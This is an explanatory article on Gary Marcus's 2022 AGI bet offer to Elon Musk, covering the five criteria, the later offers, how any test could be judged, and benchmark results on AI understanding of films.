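# Gary Marcus's 2022 AGI bet offer to Elon Musk: the five criteria and how close AI has come to them

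## What did Gary Marcus offer Elon Musk in 2022?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of the methods behind current AI. On 31 May 2022 he published an open letter offering Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, a $100,000 bet. Musk had just predicted that AI with human-level general intelligence would probably exist by 2029. The letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (Marcus, 2022), listed five tasks, ranging from following the story of a film to rewriting mathematical proofs so that a computer can check them. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five in 2029, and Marcus would win if it could not.

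Musk never replied, so there was no bet. Forecasters put odds on Marcus's five criteria within about two weeks of the offer, and people still use them to measure AI progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus announced a December 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Four of that bet's ten tasks came from the 2022 list.

### Musk's remark and the AI of 2022

Musk made his prediction on 30 May in a tweet to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes him as writing "2029 feels like a pivotal year" and "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." He also hoped people would be on Mars by that date.

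Musk gave no probability with his forecast and did not say what would count as AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, as opposed to narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess or predicting how proteins fold. Beyond that contrast, definitions differ. VentureBeat (2022), reporting on the exchange, described AGI as the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a person can. Marcus defined it as something "flexible and general" whose resourcefulness and reliability at least match a human's. By that definition, a system that does a task brilliantly nine times but talks nonsense the tenth is too unreliable to count. Shane Legg, the co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who gave the term its current use, told Marcus he was happy with the wording. It also fits the older literature. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi,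 Capraro and Marcus, cites a formal definition that Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007, which describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments.

The AI of 2022 was based on deep learning, as today's is. A deep-learning system is a network of simple arithmetic units arranged in many layers. The connections between units can number in the billions, and training adjusts their strengths until the network's outputs fit a huge collection of examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A large language model is a deep-learning network that has learned to predict text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Many newer models also handle images, sound and video.

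That spring, people were talking about OpenAI's language model, GPT-3, and its image generator, DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions. ChatGPT came out six months later. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) granted that AI could already recognise speech and hold "surrealistic but entertaining conversations about virtually any topic", but complained of bizarre errors that no one knew how to prevent.

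In 2022, AI was far from being able to do the tasks on Marcus's list. GPT-3 could take in only a few thousand words at a time, about a chapter of a novel. No publicly available language model could watch a film. Programmers were starting to use assistants such as GitHub's Copilot, which could suggest the next few lines or a short function but could not write a 10,000-line program. Agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop with tools so that they can act, see the result and continue, were hardly in use. They have since done much to improve AI's ability to write code.

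Of the five criteria, reading looked the closest to being met. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) pointed out that Google's language model LaMDA could already hold a conversation about *Les Misérables*. But people have been writing about the novel for a century and a half, and a model trained on their commentary could discuss it without having worked anything out from the book itself.

Some researchers thought that larger networks with more computing power would reach AGI without any fundamentally new idea, a view called the scaling hypothesis. In the same month as Musk's tweet, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (Fortune, 2025). Marcus thought this view was wrong, and his letter is easiest to understand as a reply to it.

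### The five criteria

Marcus worded the criteria as predictions of failure: in 2029, AI will not be able to do this or that. Turned round into tasks, they are:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on. Who are the characters, and what are their conflicts and motivations? Marcus had proposed this test in *The New Yorker* in 2014 under the name "comprehension challenge".
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts and motivations. The key, he wrote, would be "going beyond the literal text".
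3. Work as a competent cook in "an arbitrary kitchen". This extends a test from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who asked for a machine that could go into a strange house and make a cup of coffee.
4. Reliably write "bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", starting from a description in ordinary language or from exchanges with a user who is no expert. Gluing together code from existing libraries, the ready-made components that programmers share, does not count.
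5. Take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature", in the ordinary prose that mathematicians write, and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

The criteria are ordered by how hard they are for people, from following a film, which almost anyone can do, to formalising a proof, which takes expertise that very few people have. There was never much reason to expect the same order of difficulty for machines. People on Twitter immediately began guessing which criterion would be met first.

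Much of the difficulty comes from the words "reliably" and "arbitrary". An AI must read and code reliably, so one good answer or one clean program would not be enough. It must also be able to cook in any kitchen and translate any proof. A robot that has practised for months in one test kitchen has not met the third criterion, and a program that can translate only the proofs in one well-chosen textbook has not met the fifth.

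Marcus adapted the list from something he had just written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*. They wrote it at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates into forecasts. This probably explains the style of the criteria, because a forecasting site needs questions that someone can eventually answer yes or no, unlike "Will AGI exist?"

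Marcus proposed that Musk would win if he "or anyone else" met at least three of the five criteria in 2029. He argued that meeting only one or two would not be enough, because nobody could then claim to have achieved the "general" part of general intelligence. In June 2024, he added to the letter that a single system would have to meet all three.

### Why Marcus expected to win

Marcus's argument centred on rare cases. A network that learns from examples does well in everyday situations because its training data contains enormous numbers of them. Demonstrations tend to use these situations, so they look impressive. But there are endlessly many kinds of unusual situation (the "long tail"), and each turns up so seldom that the training data may contain almost no examples of it. People cope because they can reason about things they have never seen before. Marcus doubted that the networks could,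 and described what Tesla's cars did as "a kind of glorified hash-table-like lookup", meaning roughly that they retrieved a stored response without reasoning about the situation.

He had made the same point in a 2016 interview, when driverless cars were doing very well in clear weather in Palo Alto and badly in snow or rain. He also had a more recent example from a few weeks before the letter, when a Tesla Model Y moving under its "summon" feature ran into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Parked jets are presumably rare in driving data. Marcus claimed that nobody yet had a robust solution, and that the field would have to invest in ideas other than deep learning to find one before the decade ended. He did not call the problem unsolvable.

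Marcus next argued that intelligence is broad, quoting the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who hold that "the mind is not one thing" but a collection of parts that work in different ways. He thought deep learning was decent at recognising objects but much weaker at planning, reading and understanding language. He had used the same pie chart to make this point for about five years and had barely needed to change it. He was willing to keep deep learning as one tool among many, but someone still had to invent the missing tools, take them from the laboratory into production, and integrate them, which no one had done before. He thought seven years was a short time for that. He expected household robots to be especially slow to arrive because every home is different and has its own hazards, whereas engineers design roads in much the same way from one town to the next.

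Marcus thought that even with all the tools in hand, people would lack a method for putting them together. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can step through the code, rule out causes and find the faulty line. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody understands. Engineers instead collect more data, add layers, retrain and see what happens, and fixing one fault often creates another. As evidence, Marcus pointed to the logbook that Facebook researchers published from the training of their language model OPT, which candidly records what went wrong. He expected that Musk could win only if someone also worked out how to get verifiable code from deep learning, meaning code that can be proved to do what it should.

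Marcus also pointed to Musk's record. In 2015 Musk had said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and by Marcus's account he had said much the same every year since. This is a fair criticism of Musk but weak evidence about AI, since someone who was wrong about cars could still be right about language models. Musk's record is a reason to disregard his date for AGI, but not a basis for choosing a better one. Marcus was fairly vague about his own date, telling VentureBeat that things might change in fifty or even twenty years.

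The arguments about rare cases, breadth and debugging all assume that bigger networks with more data would keep failing in the same ways as the networks of 2022. De Freitas and others who trusted in scale denied this, and in mid-2022 neither side could prove its case. Marcus also gave reasons to think that AGI was far off, but Musk needed AI to do only three of the five tasks to win the bet. Someone could agree with everything Marcus said about the nature of intelligence and still think that AI might manage three of the tasks within seven years, perhaps with systems that nobody would want to call general.

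### The pledges, and no answer

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and academic, was the first to match Marcus's stake. He thought the bet "terrific, fair and provocative". Others joined in on Twitter, bringing the pledges to $500,000. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested placing the wager on Long Bets, a website for public predictions where the stakes go to charity. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the site and of the Long Now Foundation behind it, offered Marcus whatever help was necessary.

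Kelly proposed to host the bet alongside a related one between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Their bet, which also ends in 2029, is on whether a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades and helped popularise the term, tweeted that success on Marcus's tests would mean real progress. The organisers of World Summit AI, a large industry conference, offered to stage a debate.

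Musk did not respond to any of this. On 3 June Wadhwa and Marcus repeated the challenge in *Fortune*, where they conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" to Musk. They wrote that the money was meant to make a public figure stand by what he says, and that if he would not bet, he should admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches. They also suspected that talk of imminent AGI helped Tesla by drawing attention away from its self-driving software. The Next Web published a piece the same day calling Musk a chicken. On 7 June Marcus added a note to his letter saying that after a week and extensive press coverage, he had still heard nothing.

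Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believed about 2029. Winning would have gained him nothing he would notice, and losing would have been embarrassing, so he had reason to stay quiet either way. Marcus had ended the letter by asking Musk to get in touch so that they could agree on ground rules. That conversation never took place, so the terms remained as Marcus's side had drafted them.

Matthew Barnett, who regularly writes questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted all five criteria there. In *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, he kept close to Marcus's wording, specifying "an arbitrary kitchen before 2030". By mid-June, the combined forecasts implied that Musk would probably win. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, remarked that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by taking Musk's place.

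Not everyone in 2022 thought the criteria were absurdly far off, even though no system of the time came near meeting most of them. Alexander had also asked Marcus to estimate whether the first AGI would rest mostly on deep learning, but Marcus gave no clear estimate because he doubted that anyone could put a number on "mostly". That question is closer than the bet to what the two camps disagreed about. The five criteria don't require a system to work in any particular way, so deep learning alone could win the bet for Musk if it were good enough.

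### The offers of 2024

Two years later Musk made a much stronger claim. In an April 2024 interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he said that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. His reason was that the computing power dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that this brought forward his earlier date of 2029 for "full" AGI, and that Musk's forecasts often prove premature when they concern products he is trying to sell. By then Musk had his own AI company, xAI, and was looking for investors.

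Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that it would not happen. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor and the chief executive of ingk.com, proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus offered Musk the larger bet in a second open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

The 2024 terms were far more favorable to Marcus than those of 2022. A few days later, Marcus explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he understood Musk to be claiming that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do. To win, he and Hankejh needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not, and he thought there were at least hundreds of candidates, possibly millions. Marcus would have lost the 2022 bet if AI had managed three of the five tasks, but he would have won the 2024 bet even if AI had mastered nearly everything. He admitted that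 in Musk's position he would not have taken the bet either.

To make the point, he listed things he seriously doubted AI would do by the end of 2025. Two closely resembled the 2022 criteria: following the twists of a mainstream film it hadn't seen before and knowing when to laugh, and walking into random kitchens to make coffee or breakfast. Others were new, including babysitting in an unfamiliar home, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing books of Pulitzer Prize quality. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about a few of them.

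Musk did not answer this time either. *The Wall Street Journal* asked his staff about the bet and got no reply. One of Marcus's readers had set up a prediction market, where 93 per cent of participants, including Marcus, expected Musk to decline.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus recorded that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Musk implicitly agreed, since he was still predicting it for the future. PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives* quotes him as expecting AGI in 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to NDTV's *Will have AI smarter than any human by year end* (2026), he said that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of that year and would come "no later than next year". On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, a claim that leaves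 out physical work such as cooking. All three dates are earlier than 2029, his original prediction, which had seemed bold when Marcus challenged it. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) also doubted the end-of-2027 prediction and says he offered another million dollars against it, but had received no reply by 2 September.

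## How would anyone decide whether a criterion had been met?

Marcus named no judge and no pass mark, and he set almost no limits on cost or human help, so he and Musk would still have had a lot to settle if Musk had accepted the bet. In *Fortune*, Wadhwa and Marcus called the five conditions "very specific", which fairly describes the tasks but not how they would be tested.

### What the two men never settled

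Each man would have had a reason not to let the other judge. People already argue about how Marcus scores his own predictions. One user of Manifold, a website where people bet on the answers to questions, mostly with play money, set up a market on a different list of Marcus's predictions and called his scoring of his 2024 forecasts "somewhat debatable". The user planned to settle the market by "general consensus" instead, admitted that this was vague, and promised not to bet.

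Bettors who trust each other can settle a bet without a judge. According to one participant, the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* follows what Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made an earlier bet, say about the outcome. Marcus and Musk seem unlikely to manage that. Marcus and Brundage agreed on a panel of judges for their later bet.

A neutral judge would not settle every dispute. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* reviews milestones for which AI researchers had predicted dates, and it counts writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks as unmet. A reader replied that writing such essays seemed to be a central use of ChatGPT.

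The deadline is also unclear. Marcus wrote "in 2029", which could mean that AI must have the ability by the start of the year or by its end. Metaculus questions such as *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* have "before 2030" in their titles, and the Manifold questions on the criteria also run to the end of 2029. The later deadline favours Musk, since it adds a year to a period of about six and a half years.

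*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, another public challenge, has tighter terms than Marcus's. Its authors offered even odds up to 1 January 2026, or three to one in their own favour up to 1 January 2030, that no more than one event on their list would happen. One of the events is a score above 80 per cent on every task in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, which anyone can check. But a model might reach that score without being good at much besides exams, whereas Marcus's tasks are closer to things people want done.

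Marcus allowed a coding system to talk to a non-expert user but otherwise set no rules on help or money. He did not say, for example, whether a robot cook could call a human operator when it gets stuck, or how long engineers may spend preparing a system for the test. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* includes a rule for preparation time. If no direct result settles the matter, its creator will estimate the chance that one engineer could have got an existing system to succeed with four months' work.

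Whether a system meets a criterion can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. A system that succeeds on one attempt in twenty has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in sixty independent attempts. If its makers can retry without limit and show only the best result, a poor system will look good. Manifold's question *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able to write a sophisticated 2000 line program?* requires the AI to work "without human intervention". One participant pointed out that this rules out making many attempts, and another concluded that the AI would have to be reliable or check its own work.

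Marcus's wording suggests a demonstration would be enough. He predicted AI would "not be able to" do these things, and did not require anyone to sell or release the system that did them. Similar questions differ on this point. Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* requires only that the AI be "confirmed to exist", while *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (LordNPython, 2023) requires one that anybody can use. A demonstration is weaker evidence than general use, because its makers can choose the case, rehearse it and discard failed takes.

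### "Arbitrary" and "reliably"

Marcus used "arbitrary" in the kitchen and proof criteria and "reliably" in the novel and coding criteria. The film criterion uses "accurately" instead. Summaries can easily omit "arbitrary" and "reliably". Two weeks after the letter, Astral Codex Ten shortened the kitchen criterion to working "as a cook in a kitchen" and left "reliably" out of the novel and coding criteria.

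"Arbitrary" means that a system must succeed on cases its builder did not choose, but the result may depend on who does choose them. In *Fortune*, the arbitrary kitchen became "any old random kitchen", which suggests picking kitchens at random. Most of them would then be fairly ordinary, and a robot that has trouble in one kitchen in a thousand would probably never be tested in that kitchen. Mathematicians use the word more strictly. When they prove something about an arbitrary triangle, they have proved it for every triangle, so a single counterexample would disprove the claim. On that meaning, Marcus could look for the most difficult kitchen he could find and test the robot there.

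Manifold's *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* lets the critic choose the questions. The answer is yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer but a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. A chatbot could be right on nearly everything people normally ask it and still fail this test. The rules exclude "bizarre hacking-like tricks". A test of arbitrary kitchens would need a similar rule, since someone determined enough could find a kitchen to defeat any human cook.

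"Reliably" implies a success rate, but Marcus gave none. Specifying a rate can change how people bet. The Manifold question *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line codebase*, about reorganising a large program without changing what it does, required 95 per cent average reliability. One trader cited that figure as a reason to bet against, having found GPT-4 right perhaps 80 per cent of the time. Another asked whether any successful example would count, since someone could surely contrive one, or whether the question's creator would pick programs at random.

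A success rate also needs a unit, such as a question or a whole book. Suppose an AI answers 95 per cent of questions about novels correctly and a judge asks twenty questions about each book. If the errors are independent, the AI gets a perfect score on only about one book in three. The effect is larger for code. Even a programmer careful enough to make a mistake in only one line out of every 10,000 would produce a bug-free 10,000-line program only about 37 per cent of the time.

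### How many trials would it take?

If a judge requires a system to pass all twenty independent trials, a system that passes each trial with probability p will meet the requirement with probability p²⁰. That probability is about 0.82 for a system with a 99 per cent success rate and 0.36 for one with a 95 per cent success rate. The judge would therefore reject almost one in five of the systems that fail once in a hundred tries, and accept more than a third of those that fail once in twenty.

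A perfect twenty also says less about the true success rate than it seems to. The usual convention, 95 per cent confidence, is to exclude a success rate if a system with that rate would do so well less than 5 per cent of the time. Since 0.86²⁰ is just under 0.05, a perfect twenty excludes only rates below about 86 per cent. The system might still fail one time in eight. Longer runs exclude more:

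| Trials, all successful | Success rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | below about 86% |
| 59 | below 95% |
| 299 | below 99% |
| 2,995 | below 99.9% |

So it takes 299 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If it fails once along the way, the number rises to 473. Barnett's cooking question caps failures at 1 per cent but requires as few as twenty dishes. In a test that short, one spoiled dish makes the failure rate 5 per cent, and even a perfect score is far too little evidence to prove a rate of 1 per cent.

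For most of the criteria, running 299 trials would be a large undertaking. Someone judging the code would have to check about three million lines for bugs. Proofs would be easier to judge because a computer can check the logic of each translation, though a person would still have to confirm that the translation states the original theorem.

These figures assume that each trial is drawn at random from the cases that matter and that failures are independent. Real failures tend to cluster. A robot that can't work a gas hob will fail in every kitchen that has one, and an AI that believes a novel's lying narrator may get half the questions about that novel wrong. A judge therefore learns much less from twenty questions about one novel than from one question about each of twenty novels.

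The same arithmetic makes Marcus's argument about rare cases hard to test. If an awkward kind of kitchen makes up 1 per cent of all kitchens, a random sample of twenty will miss it 82 per cent of the time. Marcus could accept a perfect score and still maintain that the robot would fail where it had little training data, and Musk could reply that nobody had shown him such a failure. The evidence would be consistent with both positions, so they would have needed to agree in advance on which of them had to prove his case.

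### Lenient, ordinary and strict readings

Much of the disagreement over whether AI has met a criterion comes from people applying different standards. On a lenient reading, AI meets the criterion if it can sometimes do the task. On an ordinary reading, it must do the task as reliably as a competent person. A strict reading takes Marcus's words literally, so "arbitrary" means every case and "bug-free" means no bugs.

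Suppose a robot cooks one dinner in each of 100 randomly chosen kitchens, and 94 of the dinners are edible. Professional cooks make the same dinners in the same kitchens and also succeed in 94. The robot passes on the lenient reading, which requires only one success, and on the ordinary reading, which requires it to match the professionals. It fails on the strict reading, which requires success in every kitchen. If the professionals had succeeded in 99, the same result would pass only on the lenient reading.

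The ordinary reading is probably closest to what Marcus meant. His definition of AGI requires reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" that of human intelligence, and he asked for a "competent" cook, which is a standard people meet. The professionals in the example would also fail under the strict reading, so it can't be a test of human-level ability. Still, Marcus wrote "bug-free" and "arbitrary", and a bettor with money at stake could insist on those words.

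The lenient reading fits the letter least well. Marcus complained in 2022 that AI did impressive things only some of the time, so a system that did these five things only some of the time would hardly answer his complaint.

An ordinary reading requires comparing the AI with a person, and for proofs it isn't obvious who that should be. In the comments on Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, one participant said that an average mathematics PhD couldn't do the task. Another agreed but thought the criterion fair anyway, since Marcus wasn't claiming that it matched human capabilities exactly. The sensible comparison is a specialist in formal proof who has enough time, although no single specialist knows every branch of mathematics.

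### How Metaculus and Manifold settle their questions

Forecasting sites have to settle these matters in order to resolve their questions. Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for a yes or a no. For Barnett's cooking question, the site's administrators use their discretion in applying them. Administrators can also annul a question, which closes it without an answer. LordNPython's question about working programs, opened in June 2023, was annulled a year later.

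On Manifold, traders buy shares in yes or no, and the price serves as a probability. The person who posts the question usually decides the answer. A user called vluzko posted questions there about Marcus's criteria and warned, "Judgment will be by me, not Gary Marcus."

vluzko plans to personally run the test for Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*. He will choose a novel published after the model was trained, so that the model can't rely on what critics have written about it, then give the model the whole text and ask it questions. He has not said how many questions he will ask or how many the model must get right, so he will have to judge what counts as "reliably".

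He was more explicit elsewhere. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, he called "bug-free" silly and untestable and compared the AI with human programmers instead, which amounts to the ordinary reading. For proofs, he took "arbitrary" to mean at least 75 per cent of a year's new papers, so an AI could fail on the hardest quarter of mathematics and still get a yes.

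Marcus did not agree to any of this. He and Davis had written an earlier version of the criteria for someone working with Metaculus, but he never promised to accept the site's verdict, and vluzko expressly kept him out of the judging. If Manifold's question on proofs resolved yes, Marcus could fairly object that "arbitrary" proofs does not mean three-quarters of them. A yes to Metaculus's question on whether "more than two" of the five achievements will happen would not show that one system had managed them all, as his 2024 clarification requires. A no would not bind Musk either. If a robot cook failed to meet Barnett's 1 per cent limit, Musk could reply that Marcus's letter contains no such number.

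## Can AI watch a film and say accurately what is going on?

The film criterion is eight years older than the 2022 offer. In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old boy from Odessa and convinced about a third of the judges in a Turing test that it was human. Marcus thought it had succeeded by dodging their questions, and he proposed a harder test in *The New Yorker*. As he recalls in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, a program would have to "watch any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video and answer questions about its content". One of his sample questions was why Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. A program can't answer that with a joke or find the answer in any single frame of the series.

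Marcus also wanted stories that the program could not have read about. Vice's *Forget the Turing test we need a Turing championship* quotes him as suggesting films or books "that haven't already been summarized on the web". Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, proposed generating the questions through a game for three people: a reader who has seen the film, a guesser who hasn't, and a judge who has. The judge compares the other two players' answers without knowing who gave which, and the game ends when the judge can no longer tell the two apart. The guesser is there to expose questions that people could answer without seeing the film.

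Marcus's bet with Brundage is stricter than his 2022 offer because it requires a mainstream film that the system has not seen before and has read no reviews of. The 2022 offer does not exclude films the system has already seen or read about, so the film could be *Casablanca*. Under the Brundage bet, the system must follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and explain how the characters' conflicts and motivations changed. It must also summarise the film without giving away spoilers or making anything up.

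Some time after making that bet, Marcus asked in a comment on Astral Codex Ten whether anyone had solved the 2014 challenge, and answered "of course not". A reader replied that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini about any video, but the reader had no figures on its accuracy.

### How a model takes in a film

A language model receives a film as still frames, which software copies from it at regular intervals, often one a second. A neural network called an encoder converts each frame into tokens, the small units in which the model handles all its input. (In text, a token is a word or part of one.) The sound becomes tokens too, or the model gets subtitles instead. The software puts all this in order and adds the user's question, and the model writes its answer by predicting one token after another. Everything has to fit into the context window, the most the model can take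 in at once.

A two-hour film sampled at one frame a second gives 7,200 frames. Google's earlier documentation, which *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes, put each frame at 258 tokens and each second of sound at 32. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* now lists a default of 70 tokens per frame for some models. If sound still takes 32 tokens a second, the totals are:

| | At 258 tokens per frame | At 70 tokens per frame |
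|---|---|---|
| 7,200 frames | 1,857,600 | 504,000 |
| Two hours of sound | 230,400 | 230,400 |
| Whole film | 2,088,000 | 734,400 |

A million-token context window can therefore hold the film at the newer rate but not at the older one. Google Cloud, however, still limits videos to about 45 minutes with sound and about an hour without. These limits may be left over from the older rate, since an hour of frames at 258 tokens each would nearly fill the window. A user with a two-hour film would have to cut it into parts or speed it up. Neither wager rules this out, and the Brundage bet allows roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

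Films normally run at 24 frames a second, so sampling one frame a second skips 23 of every 24. A glance that lasts a quarter of a second has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Google warned in its documentation that fast action might lose detail.

Some models get far fewer frames. *Long Story Short* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2024; updated 2026), a test based on short films, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 up to 500 frames per film. Over a two-hour film, that would be one frame every 14 seconds. Shots in the test's films last 5.5 seconds on average, so if a feature film were cut at the same pace, GPT-5 would get no frames from most of its shots.

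On 1 September 2026 Google introduced an alternative for some Gemini models that lets the model choose which parts of a video to load and how closely to sample them. According to Agentpedia (2026), Google claims the method uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens and improves accuracy by up to 7 per cent, but these are best-case figures from the company selling the product. The method should work well when a question points to a particular scene. It may help less with plot twists, which often depend on something that seemed unimportant when it happened, so the model has no obvious reason to go back and look at it.

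### Scores on films and other long videos

*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test to Marcus's criterion. Annotators watched 53 full-length films and wrote 868 pairs of statements about them, each with one true statement and one false statement that differed by as few words as possible. They chose events that a viewer would remember without rewatching the film, and avoided trivia. The models judged each statement separately and scored a point only if they got both statements in a pair right, so random guessing would score about 25%.

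People who had watched each film once and answered from memory got 84.1 per cent of the pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 22 models, got 63.8 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the people heard the soundtrack while the models had only frames and subtitles. The human figure is also somewhat rough, because only one person judged each film.

Ghermi and colleagues asked 979 questions about the setting, characters, story and theme of 95 amateur films averaging just under 13 minutes. Each question required a one-sentence answer in the model's own words. A small language model marked the answers. Its preferences between pairs of answers matched those of human annotators 77 per cent of the time, which is not very impressive. Still, its mistakes would have to mostly lower the AI systems' scores to explain the 32-point gap between them and people.

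*Video-MME-v2* (2026) tests a more recent model on harder questions, each with eight possible answers. Its 800 videos include sport, cookery and lectures as well as stories, and almost all are shorter than 20 minutes, so it isn't a test of understanding films.

| Test | Average length | People | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaranis and colleagues | 88 minutes | 84.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.8% | 25% |
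| Ghermi and colleagues | 12.7 minutes | 91.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.3% | 0.4% |
| *Video-MME-v2* | 10.4 minutes | 94.9% | Gemini 3 Pro, 66.1% | 12.5% |

AI can look much better at understanding video on older tests than on newer ones. *WeMM-Video* (2026) lists Gemini 3.0 Flash at 86.4 on the original Video-MME and 55.6 on its successor.

All three of the best scores in the table are from 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. On the films that Zaranis and colleagues used, GPT-4o, from 2024, got 49.8 per cent of the pairs right, 14 points less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another gain of that size would leave a model about six points behind people, so the gap in late 2026 could be much smaller than the table shows.

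### Moments, motives, plots and jokes

A model can get a question about a film wrong because it never finds the relevant moment or because it misunderstands what it finds. To separate these causes, Zaranis and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on about a hundred pairs whose answers lay in a single scene. It got 59.4 per cent of the pairs right when given frames from the whole film, and 74.0 per cent when given frames from the relevant scene only. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the evidence among an hour and a half of other material. Google's new method of choosing what to load might help with this.

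Even when given the right scene, the model got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. Across the whole test, it did well with things that a film shows or states openly and worse with things that a viewer has to infer, such as a character's intentions. Pictures helped most with questions about emotions, which faces can show, and subtitles helped most with questions about causes, which usually take dialogue to explain.

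Following a plot also requires connecting scenes that are far apart. Ghermi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download. When it answered from one shot at a time and another model picked the most likely answer, its accuracy was 22.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 25.1 per cent with ten shots at a time and 49.5 per cent with the whole film, so the model does get something from the story as a whole. But the researchers found that models still lost track of characters between scenes, missed links between distant events, and overlooked visual details that the story depended on.

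*Video-MME-v2* uses sequences of four questions to test whether a model reached its conclusion through sound reasoning. In one example, a character fakes his death. The questions cover what makes him look dead, which details don't fit, why he might have staged it, and what really happened. After the first wrong answer in a sequence, later correct answers earn no points, so a model gets little credit for guessing that a death was fake because deaths in thrillers often are. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.0 on these sequences and people scored 88.9.

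Plot twists have been hard for AI models for some time. *InfiniBench* (Ataallah, Gou and colleagues, 2024) includes questions from the film site IMDb that give away crucial parts of the plot. These were the hardest open-ended questions in the test for the models of 2024.

Researchers have given much less attention to knowing when to laugh, and none of the tests above measures it. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a survey of research on abstract ideas in video, describes an early system for detecting humour in sitcoms that missed a reference to *Slumdog Millionaire* and didn't recognise funny costumes as jokes. That system was far weaker than current models, so its failures are weak evidence about what they can do.

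*Timing In stand-up Comedy* (2026) reports an attempt to predict whether an audience would start laughing within the next two seconds. On its scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the comedian's words and the picture together scored 0.577. Predictions based on how much the audience had laughed in the previous ten seconds scored 0.643, since an audience that has just been laughing tends to laugh again. Adding the words and picture to that record of laughter improved the score by only 0.004.

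The experiment compared sources of information and did not test whether a leading chatbot gets jokes. But it suggests that a sitcom with a laughter track would be useless as a test for the Brundage bet, because a system that hears other people laughing can know when to laugh without understanding anything.

*StandUp4AI* (Barriere, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) offers better material. It collects more than 330 hours of stand-up in seven languages and marks the words at which the audience laughed. A judge could remove the laughter and ask a model where it belonged. One Astral Codex Ten reader planned to mark every chuckle in the script of a *Simpsons* episode and compare the result with Gemini's, but gave up because the available scripts didn't match the episodes as broadcast.

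### How much of the score comes from watching?

As with famous novels, a model may already know a well-known film from commentary in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Ghermi and colleagues measured this by giving language models only a film's title and a question. The best model answered 79.2 per cent of questions correctly on MovieQA, an older test based on commercial films, but none scored above 24.0 per cent on the amateur films.

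They also hid the films' identities. GPT-4 scored 71.3 per cent on MovieQA with the titles, 53.9 per cent without them, and 31.4 per cent when the researchers also replaced the characters' names. So most of its success came from recognising which film the question was about.

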